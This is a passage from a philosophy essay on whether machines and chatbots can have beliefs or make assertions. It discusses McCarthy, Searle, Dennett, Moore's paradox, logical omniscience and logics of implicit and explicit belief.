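The choice of reading matters when the axioms are false. When the altered machine prints "B(0 = 1)", it has a false belief on the usual reading, but on the rival reading it has only the true belief that this sentence follows from its axioms.

McCarthy could reply that the rival set of beliefs is not entirely different, because the two sets match sentence for sentence. He could also say that his reasoning programs do more than the toy machine. Suppose a travel program stores "The last flight leaves at six" and books a seat on the five o'clock flight. The belief that the last flight leaves at six helps explain the booking. The belief that this sentence follows from the program's data helps explain it only if the program also takes what follows from its data to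 be true. Machines that act therefore give us evidence for the ordinary reading that we cannot get from the toy machine.

### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and asks readers to take it seriously. The remark would mean that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children. Searle thinks the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He also argues that a science of the mind must tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that one that ascribes beliefs to most machines has failed to do so.

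Searle acknowledges that he asserts the first point without argument, but he does explain why people describe machines in mental terms. Tools serve our purposes, so we find it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle regards this as metaphor. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he thinks a thermostat's states could be none of these. He also insists that the difference between what has a mind and what does not must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them.

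In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that he had never said that all machinery has beliefs. He held that we should ascribe beliefs only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, and where the beliefs satisfy criteria like his. A thermostat sometimes qualifies. If an adult tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to go off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe empty sets and sets with one member, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the system worse.

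The comparison is only partly convincing, because the ordinary laws of arithmetic hold for 0 and 1, whereas several of McCarthy's criteria for belief do not apply to a thermostat. He made a stronger case in *Themes from John Searle* (1987), where he described a heating system that adjusts each room to the person in it. A parent might warn a child that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her room, the system will think he is there and heat the room as he likes it. Many small improvements would turn a simple thermostat into this system, and it is hard to say which would first give it beliefs. McCarthy offered to call the simpler machine's states "weak" mental qualities, but said that the distinction between these and genuine ones was not clear to him.

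McCarthy's criteria answer Searle's worry about hurricanes. We cannot ascribe whatever beliefs we like to a hurricane, because they would have to come from observation and explain what it does as a way of achieving its goals. The usefulness of an ascription depends on who makes it, since an engineer needs it less than a child does, but its legitimacy should not. McCarthy blurred this distinction when he replied to Searle in terms of what it is useful to ascribe.

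Most of Searle's paper defends a wider claim, that running a program is never enough by itself to make a system understand anything. He imagines being locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and the replies he passes out are as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. Similarly, a clerk who could not read the notation could follow the toy machine's program, applying modus ponens by comparing shapes, and write out line 117 without knowing that it was about numbers.

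McCarthy answers that we should distinguish the person from the process he carries out. In his comments on Searle, he likens them to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, two personalities who share a body. Hyde may know no Chinese while Jekyll understands it, provided that Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding. Likewise, the clerk's ignorance does not rule out beliefs in the toy machine's theorem-printing process, but the process would still have to meet the conditions for having them.

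In *Ascriptionism*, a set of drafts from 1983, McCarthy openly accepted the view Searle found objectionable, that belief is something we ascribe rather than an intrinsic property. A child who says that her dog thinks the bone is in her left hand has no definition of belief, but she has found that talking this way helps her make sense of what dogs do. McCarthy concluded that philosophers should study such central cases and the connections between belief, desire and intention. He thought it unfruitful to look for a statement of the form "P believes p if and only if ...", the form of both the output and derivability versions.

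## Output, assertion and belief

The output version of the identification is an "if and only if" statement of the kind McCarthy distrusted. Defending it requires showing both that a machine asserts what it prints and believes what it asserts. Neither claim is obvious, since an actor speaks lines without asserting them and a liar asserts things without believing them.

### Sentences that nobody asserts

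Mathematicians often write sentences they think are false. One proof that there is no largest prime begins by supposing that there is one, P. Multiply together all the primes up to P and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that divides it exactly must be larger than P, which contradicts the supposition. A mathematician who writes "P is the largest prime" in this proof is not asserting it.

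The toy machine never prints a supposition, because its rules allow it to print only theorems. But other systems of rules permit suppositions and prove the same theorems. A machine using them could print "there is a largest prime" halfway through a proof that there is none, and on the output version it would then believe both. A defender could sensibly exclude lines that depend on a supposition, but would then be conceding that printing a line is not enough for belief, because we also have to know what the machine is using the line for.

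Even in the toy machine's printout, a sentence can appear without being put forward as true. Line 207, "p → q", contains p but leaves open whether p is true. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* points out that someone who says there will be umbrella salesmen in the street if it is raining has not said that it is raining.

The logician Gottlob Frege explained such cases by distinguishing between entertaining a thought and judging it to be true. Someone can consider whether p before she accepts that p, and the thought is the same before and after. For Frege, an assertion is the outward sign of that acceptance. Modus ponens depends on the thought staying the same, because it works only if p means the same on its own line as it does inside "p → q", where nobody asserts it.

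Frege's notation included a stroke to mark the sentences he was asserting. A machine could print the stroke too, but this would not settle whether it was asserting anything. Donald Davidson observed that if a language had a sign for assertion, actors and storytellers would also use it when they were only pretending to assert something.

People also produce sentences without asserting them when they quote or recite. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, and ants that happen to spell out the same sentence in the sand. The person understands the sentence but is not claiming it is true, while the ants are not saying anything.

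A program that lists the theorems of any theory we give it is a harder case for the output version. Given Euclid's axioms, it prints that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and given the axioms of hyperbolic geometry, it prints that they add up to less. It has not changed its mind between the two runs, and it doesn't seem to have asserted either sentence. It has only printed what follows from the axioms we typed. The toy machine differs from this program only because its programmer supplied the axioms in advance, and it is hard to see how that could turn a list into a series of assertions. People also get many of their starting points from parents and teachers, but they can come to reject them, while the toy machine would have processed any other axioms in the same way.

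### What an asserter has to do

On an account that goes back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief. Lies are a difficulty, since a liar doesn't have the belief. Max Black and Davidson therefore suggested that a speaker who asserts p represents herself as believing p, whether or not she does.

The older form of the account makes the output version circular. We are supposed to learn what the machine believes from what it asserts, but we cannot tell whether it asserts anything until we know whether it has beliefs to express. The newer form avoids the circle, but it needs an explanation of how a speaker represents herself as believing p. According to Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, she intends her hearer to take her words as a reason to think that she believes p. The toy machine has no intentions about hearers, and would print the same lines if nobody were there to read them.

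Bernard Williams raised a further problem in 1973, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote. After describing a machine as making assertions, he said that the word needed heavy scare quotes, because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If he is right, the output version undermines itself. It guarantees that the machine believes whatever it prints, so the two can never differ, and printing a sentence therefore doesn't count as asserting it.

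On a second account, someone who asserts p commits herself to its truth. We expect her to defend p against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it true, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. The toy machine does some of this. Its derivation of line 117 fully justifies "1 + 1 = 2", and it never contradicts itself. But it has no rule for withdrawing a line, so it would keep deriving consequences from a false axiom however strong the evidence against that axiom.

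A person can also be committed to a claim without asserting it. Someone who asserts p and "if p then q" is committed to q, even if she never thinks of q. Neri Marsili likewise holds that taking on a commitment is not enough to make an assertion (2024 article, abstract on PhilArchive).

A third group of philosophers explains assertion by the rules that govern it. Timothy Williamson's rule is that one may assert p only if one knows p. Others require that p be true, that the speaker have justification for it, or that she believe it. All the toy machine's lines satisfy the truth rule, because Peano arithmetic is sound. But a machine can conform to a rule without obeying it, so we need to know what would make a rule of assertion apply to a machine.

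In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word of a text. A model with only this training fails the first requirement, they say, since the function of its output is at most to be probable. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the agents it deals with still can't sanction it.

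Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker is open to sanction only if other agents keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. To defend the last condition, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds, but we would not say that it makes assertions or that anyone has punished it. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

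The last condition is the most doubtful of the three. A witness with an hour to live has little to lose if the court stops believing him, yet he can still testify. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is at least the kind of being that others can sanction. Young children are a harder case because, as Williams and Bayne point out, losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense. Yet when a toddler answers "zoo!" to a question about what she did today, she seems to be doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo.

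Williams and Bayne conclude that assertion comes in degrees. They call a toddler a "proto-asserter" because she has some of the abilities that assertion requires, or weak forms of them, much as a child taking her first steps is not quite a walker. They also count chatbots as proto-asserters, with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots can defend and retract what they print, and they can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. The thermometer can do none of this, so Williams and Bayne can exclude it without Butlin and Viebahn's last condition. The toy machine can give its derivations as reasons, but is otherwise much closer to the thermometer than to the toddler.

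Perhaps a person, rather than the machine, makes the assertion. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared machine speech to the speech of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Similarly, a mathematician might publish the toy machine's printout and vouch for every line. She would then be asserting line 40,312, even if she had never read it. This does not support the output version, because any belief the printout expressed would be hers, not the machine's.

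Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that when we talk to a chatbot, we make believe that its literally meaningless outputs have a meaning. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators. Their objection is reasonable for chatbots, but the toy machine is a kind of calculator, and Mallory's account fits it fairly well. Marchal may be playing a similar game of make-believe when he "interviews" a machine about itself, and such a game can still teach the players some mathematics.

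In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever propose revising each theory of assertion by abstracting from its human features until it fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced such a revised theory or shown that it is better than the existing ones. Even if someone does, it may not help the output version. We have good reason to infer belief from assertion in people because of how people assert things, and the inference weakens as those human features are removed from the notion of assertion.

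### Why avowals are good evidence

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett gave two conditions that must hold before we can apply the concept of belief to a creature that talks. More often than not, its beliefs must be true, and more often than not, it must believe what it avows. An avowal is a speaker's statement of what it believes, and Dennett thought it made no difference here whether the speaker says "p" or "I believe that p".

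His reasons are partly evolutionary. A capacity for forming mostly false beliefs would be useless to an animal, and Dennett argued that it would not count as a capacity for belief. Similarly, a capacity for making mostly false reports would not count as communication. He did not intend the conditions as advice. "Believe only what is true" is useless advice, because we can follow it only by believing what we already think is true.

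The second condition makes avowals good evidence of belief, but it is weaker than the output version because it allows exceptions and does not require beliefs to be avowed. Dennett, for example, attributes beliefs to a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, although mice avow nothing.

Dennett adds that others can ask a speaker who asserts p for evidence that p is true, and also for evidence from her behaviour that she really believes it. If the toy machine prints "1 + 1 = 2", its derivation is evidence that the line is true, but the only behavioural evidence that the machine believes it is more printing. A defender of the output version would say that the demand for behavioural evidence is a mistake, because printing the line is all that believing it involves. But then a machine's avowals would be accurate by definition, and we could learn nothing from their accuracy.

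The two conditions can also conflict. If someone avows two contradictory beliefs, we can assume that she is rational and tell her that she can't mean what she is saying, or we can take her word and attribute irrational beliefs to her. Dennett thought that neither position was stable, and that examining her brain would not settle the matter. On the output version, a machine believes whatever it prints, so if it prints that London is the capital of France and then that it is not, it believes both.

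### Lying and self-deception

McCarthy allowed for lies by excluding assertions that serve a goal of deceiving someone. The output version cannot exclude them. Suppose a poker program displays "I have a strong hand" whenever its cards are poor, then folds if its opponent raises. On the output version, the program believes that its hand is strong as soon as the words appear, so it cannot bluff.

If a speaker knows that her hearer expects her to lie, she can also deceive him by asserting what she believes. Her assertion then matches her belief, but she isn't trying to share that belief with him.

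A self-deceived speaker is sincere. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* begins with statements that Eric Schwitzgebel cares about believing, such as that women and men are equally intelligent. He feels sincere inner assent when he reflects on them. But a man could feel this and still be surprised whenever a woman made a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks that such a man does not fully have the belief, because having it depends on how he lives as well as what he says to himself. Ruth Barcan Marcus also rejected the view that believing consists in assenting to sentences. Someone who disagrees can say that the man has the belief but often fails to act on it. On either view, we can't tell from his word alone how he will treat the women he works with.

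### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. Other people can say the same thing about her, and she can say it about herself in the past tense, but it is absurd for her to assert it now.

The usual explanation is that the absurdity comes from asserting the sentence. She represents herself as believing that it is raining when she asserts it, and then she denies believing it. The absurdity disappears if she only supposes that the sentence is true, or reads it aloud from a worksheet.

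The paradox is also an argument against treating belief and assertion as the same thing. If they were the same, the sentence would mean "It is raining, but I am not asserting that it is". Anyone who asserted that would be saying something false, like someone who says aloud that she is silent. But Moore's sentence is true if it is raining and the speaker thinks it is dry.

If we read B as "I believe", the toy machine's formula "p and not Bp" is a close counterpart of Moore's sentence. If the machine could prove this formula, it could prove both p and not Bp. But whenever p is a theorem, Bp is a theorem too, so the machine would contradict itself. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine never prints a sentence of this form. Some of these sentences are still true, such as "G and not BG", because Gödel's sentence G is true and the machine cannot prove it.

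This supports calling theorems beliefs, because it reproduces a sentence that can be true although the believer cannot consistently accept it. But it supports the derivability version, not the output version. At line 207 the machine has not yet printed that there is no largest prime, so if B meant "I have printed", the sentence "there is no largest prime and not B(there is no largest prime)" would be true. The sentence is false with B as logicians define it, because the theorem is derivable.

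Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise Moore's paradox. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't" to each. They told the models that an imaginary speaker had said the resulting sentence and asked whether it made sense. Nearly all the models, like people, accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, the "I don't believe that" sentences less often and the contradictions least often.

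In another test, Robin read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and then added her own comment. This raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. So most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reciting it, at least when someone else was speaking.

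Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would say in various situations, and separately what situation she was probably in when she said something. The two sets of answers often did not match. For example, most of the models ruled out Moore's sentence as something Robin would say when she has good evidence for a statement but believes the opposite. But when told that she had said it, many of them accepted that situation as an explanation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They note that larger commercial models may behave differently. The experiment concerns how models judge Robin's assertions. Finding out whether a model itself asserts or believes anything would require other tests, such as checking whether it keeps to its statements under pressure.

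### Belief and opinion

Some sentences of Moore's kind may be sensible. Zheng and colleagues describe a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and watched other people cross safely, so she has good grounds for saying that it is safe. But she keeps stepping back and still expects the glass to give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", and her listeners would understand her.

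Dennett's essay "How to Change Your Mind", in his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, offers a way to describe her. It draws on work by Ronald de Sousa to distinguish beliefs from opinions. Beliefs are the states we attribute from the intentional stance. They come in degrees, and animals have them. To have an opinion is to have committed oneself to the truth of a sentence, rather like having bet on it. Only language users have opinions, and in Dennett's view, changing one's mind means changing an opinion. The woman is of the opinion that the skywalk is safe while believing that it might break. Self-deception can work similarly, when someone has committed himself to a flattering sentence that has little influence on what he does.

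The output version is a much better account of opinion than of belief, and there is a good case for calling the toy machine's printed lines opinions. Each one is a particular sentence, and the machine has either printed a given sentence or it has not. Once it has printed a sentence, it can use it as a premise, which is much of what people do with sentences they have accepted. The machine never acts on its theorems, but this matters less for opinions, which can exist without much effect on behaviour. And nobody expects it to have an opinion about a theorem it has not reached.

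The main objection is that a machine can print a sentence without committing itself to it. Someone who bets on a sentence stands to lose something if it is false, but the toy machine loses nothing if line 117 is false. This objection resembles Butlin and Viebahn's point about credibility, but it does not depend on their view that a machine must be conscious or care about something. A person usually accepts a sentence because she has some reason to think it true and wants to get things right, whereas the toy machine prints the next line because its program specifies it.

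A similar theory in Keith Frankish's book *Mind and Supermind* suggests another objection. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankish distinguishes a "basic mind", whose beliefs are non-conscious and come in degrees, from a "supermind", whose beliefs are conscious, all-or-nothing and expressible in language. The supermind depends on the basic mind, because what someone has accepted in words depends on her basic beliefs and desires, such as a desire to stand by what she has said. If opinions depend on beliefs in this way, a machine with no beliefs cannot have opinions either.

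Finally, the toy machine cannot withdraw a sentence. A better candidate would be a program that checked its own derivations, withdrew any line that depended on a mistake, and stopped using everything it had derived from that line. We could then say that it had held a sentence to be true and had given it up. The program would still need some way to question its axioms, or it would correct its errors in reasoning but continue to accept whatever its programmer had typed in.

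## Belief and logical consequence

The derivability version avoids these difficulties about assertion because it attributes beliefs to the machine regardless of what the machine prints, but the number of beliefs it attributes is a problem.

### A short theorem with no short proof

Some of the toy machine's theorems, like "n = n" for an enormous n, are too long to print. Others are short but have only very long proofs. With Gödel's method we can write a sentence H that amounts to "H has no derivation from the Peano axioms with fewer than 10 to the power 100 symbols". (The machine's language has no symbol for powers, but a formula of moderate length can define them.)

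If H had a derivation with fewer than 10 to the power 100 symbols, it would be a false theorem. Peano arithmetic is sound, so H has no such derivation and is therefore true. H is also a theorem, because only finitely many strings are that short, and a routine calculation can check that none of them is a derivation of H. Writing out all the checks would give a proof, but any proof of H has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms.

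Under the derivability version, the machine has believed H since line 1. A reader who followed the last paragraph probably believes H too, but she relied on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, which the machine cannot prove.

A defender might reply that people also believe things they have never considered, such as that a piano is heavier than a spoon. But most people would agree to that at once if asked, whereas the toy machine would wear out long before it reached H.

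### One wrong axiom

Suppose the programmer makes a typing error and adds the axiom "1 + 1 = 3". The machine can still derive "1 + 1 = 2", so it can derive "2 = 3". Different numbers have different successors, so it can remove an s from each side to get "1 = 2", and another to get "0 = 1". But zero is not the successor of any number, so it can also derive "not 0 = 1". Every other sentence follows from this contradiction, a result logicians call explosion.

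On the derivability version, the machine now believes every sentence in its language, including both "there is a largest prime" and "there is no largest prime". A second machine whose programmer typed "2 × 2 = 5" would have the same beliefs, even if the two printouts differed for thousands of lines. Attributing beliefs this way would not help anyone tell the two faults apart, which was one of McCarthy's purposes for such attributions.

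People with inconsistent beliefs do not believe everything that follows from them. In 1893 Frege published the axioms on which he based arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that a contradiction followed from them. "0 = 1" also follows from those axioms, but Frege never believed that 0 = 1. When he learned of the contradiction, he tried to repair the axioms.

Mathematicians can reason sensibly from suppositions that they know to be impossible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of someone who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. She might answer that non-modular elliptic curves would exist, although in classical logic every other statement would follow too.

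### Logical omniscience

The same two problems arise in the best-known logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka presented in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. If someone has no idea whether it is raining in Oslo, her beliefs fit some worlds in which it is and some in which it isn't. She believes a sentence if and only if it is true in every world that fits her beliefs.

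Suppose an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world that fits her beliefs. If she believes A, and B follows from A, then B is true in all those worlds, so she believes B too. She also believes every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. If her beliefs contradict each other, no world fits them. Since there is no world to provide an exception, every sentence counts as true in all the worlds that fit, and she believes everything. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for believing every logical consequence of what one believes.

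Hintikka knew that nobody is logically omniscient. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) quotes his remark that the logic applies to our world only so far as ours approximates one of the "most knowledgeable of possible worlds". Hintikka meant the logic partly as a standard for criticism. If A entails B, someone who believes A and follows its consequences far enough will reach B, and she cannot defend believing A while rejecting B. He also mentioned another reading, in which the logic describes what follows from someone's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

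### Three repairs

AI researchers wanted a logic for programs with limited time. A program that looks after a building might store three sentences: "Today is Sunday", "If today is Sunday, the library is empty" and "If the library is empty, the alarm is on". On Hintikka's definition, it believes that the library is empty and that the alarm is on. It also believes every logical truth, such as "it is snowing or it is not snowing". If the program then stores a message from the caretaker that the alarm is off, it believes every sentence.

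In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) distinguished a system's explicit beliefs, which it actively holds to be true, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. Implicit belief works as in Hintikka's logic. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which may be incomplete or incoherent. A situation can support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. The system explicitly believes a sentence if and only if every situation that fits its beliefs supports the sentence's truth.

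Modus ponens fails for explicit belief in Levesque's logic because a situation can support both the truth and the falsity of a sentence. Levesque treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". Say a program has stored "Today is Sunday", "If today is Sunday, the library is empty" and "If the library is empty, the alarm is on". A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of "Today is Sunday", but only the falsity of "The library is empty" and "The alarm is on". It supports the first stored sentence, the second because it supports "Today is not Sunday", and the third because it supports "The library is not empty". Because this situation fits everything the program has stored, the program does not explicitly believe that the library is empty or that the alarm is on.

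The program doesn't explicitly believe "it is snowing or it is not snowing" either, because a situation can leave out whether it is snowing. But it does explicitly believe "today is Sunday or it is snowing", since any situation that supports "today is Sunday" also supports the whole sentence. The caretaker's message adds one more explicit belief without causing an explosion, although the program now implicitly believes everything.

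Levesque argued that his logic was better suited than Hintikka's to programs that store knowledge, and was easier to compute with. But its explanation for why someone hasn't realised that the library is empty is strange. It implies that she has left open the possibility that today both is and is not Sunday, when usually she has just not put two thoughts together.

*A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige, 1983) represents a believer by a base set of sentences and a set of rules, rather than by worlds or situations. The believer believes whatever the rules derive from the base, but the rules may be too weak to derive everything that logically follows from it. If the building program's only rule is modus ponens, it believes only its three stored sentences and the two it derives from them, "The library is empty" and "The alarm is on". After the caretaker's message, it believes both that the alarm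 is on and that it is off, but it has no rule for deriving a conclusion about snow from that contradiction.

Konolige's definition is the derivability version with the rules left open, so the derivability version does not by itself make a machine logically omniscient. The toy machine is logically omniscient because its rules and logical axioms are strong enough to derive every consequence of its other axioms. Weaker rules only partly solve this problem, because Konolige assumes that a believer applies its rules wherever it can. A program with modus ponens therefore believes the last step in a chain of conditionals, whether the chain has two conditionals or a million.

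Kaplan and Schubert (2000) addressed this by treating the growth of an agent's beliefs as a finite computation. Their logic does not specify the computation, but if the computation meets certain conditions, one agent can work out another's beliefs by simulating the other's computation with its own. The toy machine's theorems could not be the result of such a computation, because no procedure that always stops can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the other sentences, as logicians showed in 1936.

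Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed three logics in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). The first extends Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. In the second, awareness logic, someone explicitly believes a sentence if and only if she implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Being aware of a sentence might mean knowing all the concepts in it, or being able to work out in the available time whether it is true. Formally, it only means that the sentence is on a list, which can contain any sentences.

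Suppose the building program's list contains its stored sentences, "The library is empty" and "The library is not empty". Before the message, the program explicitly believes that the library is empty, but not that the alarm is on, because "The alarm is on" isn't on the list. Some versions of the logic require at least one world to fit a believer's beliefs, so they cannot represent the program after the message. In versions that don't, the program implicitly believes everything, and so explicitly believes everything on its list.

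Fagin and Halpern's third logic divides a believer's beliefs into clusters, like a "society of minds", and the believer believes a sentence if at least one cluster contains it. If the caretaker's message goes into its own cluster, the program believes that the alarm is on and believes that it is off, but does not believe "the alarm is on and off". Each cluster is still logically omniscient.

| Account | Beliefs from the three stored sentences | Beliefs after the message that the alarm is off |
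|---|---|---|
| Hintikka | All their consequences and all logical truths | Every sentence |
| Levesque, explicit belief | The three sentences and trivial variants, such as "today is Sunday or it is snowing" | The same, plus "The alarm is off" and its trivial variants |
| Konolige, with modus ponens only | The three sentences, "The library is empty" and "The alarm is on" | The same, plus "The alarm is off" |
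| Awareness, with the list above | The three sentences and "The library is empty" | Everything on the list, including "The library is not empty" |
| Clusters | All their consequences and all logical truths | The same, plus "The alarm is off" and its consequences |

The standard definition of explicit belief in awareness logic is implicit belief plus awareness. This definition has trouble with people who think hard about a question without answering it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it follows from the Peano axioms, and a mathematician who accepts those axioms has spent years trying to prove it. She implicitly believes the conjecture and is aware of it, so by definition she explicitly believes it, although she would say she doesn't know whether it is true. We could say that she is not "aware" of it in the required sense until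 she has proved it, but then the account of explicit belief depends almost entirely on what "aware" means. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also finds problems in the standard definition and proposes a different framework.

### The mouse and modus ponens

Dennett supposed, for a practical reason, that believers draw consequences from their beliefs. If we attribute beliefs to something without assuming that it also believes what follows from them, we cannot rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", so we cannot predict anything.

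Dennett illustrates this with a mouse that has a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We suppose the mouse believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. We predict that it will go right. The prediction works only if the mouse combines the two beliefs by modus ponens, which it can do without contemplating laws of logic. He points out that we can also exchange beliefs for rules. For example, we could replace the belief "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" with a rule that takes the mouse from "there is a cat to the left" to "I had better not go left", and our prediction would be the same.

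There is a limit to replacing rules with beliefs, which Dennett takes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". If we replace the mouse's last rule with the belief "if both of those beliefs are true, I had better not go left", the mouse has three beliefs but still needs something to get it from them to the conclusion. A fourth belief, about the first three, would leave it in the same position, so at some point it has to draw an inference. The toy machine is close to this limit, because it has many logical axioms and one main rule.

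If a machine believes whatever it can derive, replacing a rule with an axiom often leaves its beliefs unchanged, because the theorems can stay the same. The replacement does change its beliefs on any account that counts stored sentences as beliefs. According to Dennett, the mouse's behaviour may not settle which description is right.

Dennett accepts that actual believers are imperfect. If a creature used modus ponens on some subjects and not others, we could give it a separate rule for each subject where it did. But each exception makes prediction more cumbersome, because we can no longer count on the creature's beliefs, desires and actions fitting together. With enough exceptions, we would be predicting its behavior from a description of how it works, which is the design stance.

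### Stalnaker's defence of closure

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker argued that beliefs are closed under logical consequence. If we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour, he thought, they need not resemble sentences. A mouse's belief that a cat is on its left divides the possible worlds into those where this is true and those where it isn't. On this view, sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same belief.

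True sentences of arithmetic are true in all worlds, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "there is no largest prime" express one belief, and anyone who believes the first believes the second. A student who follows a proof that there is no largest prime learns that this sentence expresses a truth, which is a fact about language. Stalnaker says that someone who fails to combine two beliefs has more than one belief state. Each state is closed under consequence, and different states guide her in different situations, much like Fagin and Halpern's clusters.

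Separate belief states explain inconsistency well, but the account of mathematics is less convincing. A student may already know what each symbol in a mathematical sentence means and how to combine the symbols. This knowledge entails that the sentence expresses a truth, so by closure she should have believed that before she saw the proof. Stalnaker can reply that this knowledge, too, belongs to separate states, but then bringing the states together looks very much like ordinary inference.

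Stalnaker's view does not support the derivability version either. On his view, if the toy machine believes that 1 + 1 = 2, it also believes Gödel's sentence G, a true sentence that the machine cannot prove.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak thought that Dennett had overlooked a middle position. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and watches her run to save it. Holmes's plan requires her to infer that the photograph is in danger, but not to see every consequence of her beliefs.

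Cherniak considers three requirements for the inferences a believer must make. The first requires none, as in the theory that people believe exactly what they would affirm. That theory resembles the output version, and Cherniak objects that it would leave us unable to predict what anyone would do. The second requires believers to make every inference that seems useful to them, but even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would fail to do this. The third requires a believer to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires. It must also remove some of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs, and avoid enough inappropriate actions. Without this last condition, a creature that behaved at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs we liked.

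Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard of rationality below perfection, and Cherniak answers that psychology can. Some inferences are harder than others, and people have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once. If a man is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that his landlord will be angry if he plays it, he should conclude that his landlord will be angry. If he hasn't yet thought of the two beliefs together, missing the conclusion is an ordinary lapse. Likewise, people can have inconsistent beliefs because they recall them in different situations.

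Cherniak admits that this leaves the standard vague, but argues that vague claims are often more useful than exact ones because they need less evidence. For example, we can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without calculating how much weight it would bear.

Making more inferences is not always more rational. Someone could derive "A and A" from A, then "A and A and A", and so on for the rest of her life without error. Cherniak argues that a creature that made only inferences of this kind could not have beliefs. The toy machine can derive far more than any person, but it does not select its inferences for their usefulness. It therefore fails even Cherniak's minimal condition for belief, unless we give it a desire to print theorems, which any inference would satisfy equally well.

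### Probabilities for unproved sentences

People also have degrees of confidence in mathematical claims that nobody has proved. Standard probability theory cannot describe this, because it too requires logical omniscience. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every sentence implies every theorem. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfectly rational reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

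"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to sentences while theorems are still being proved. A slow deductive process, which the toy machine could carry out, supplies it with theorems one after another. Each sentence has an imaginary share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Traders try to profit from mistakes in the prices. Roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

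Suppose the inductor priced each sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. If about a tenth of these sentences are true, a trader who kept selling the shares would gain an average of 40 cents on each. So for large n, the price must settle at about 10 cents, unless an efficient method predicts the digits better. Similarly, if a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, a trader can profit when the prices of "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" add up to more than $1. The inductor can learn to avoid such prices before anyone has run the program.

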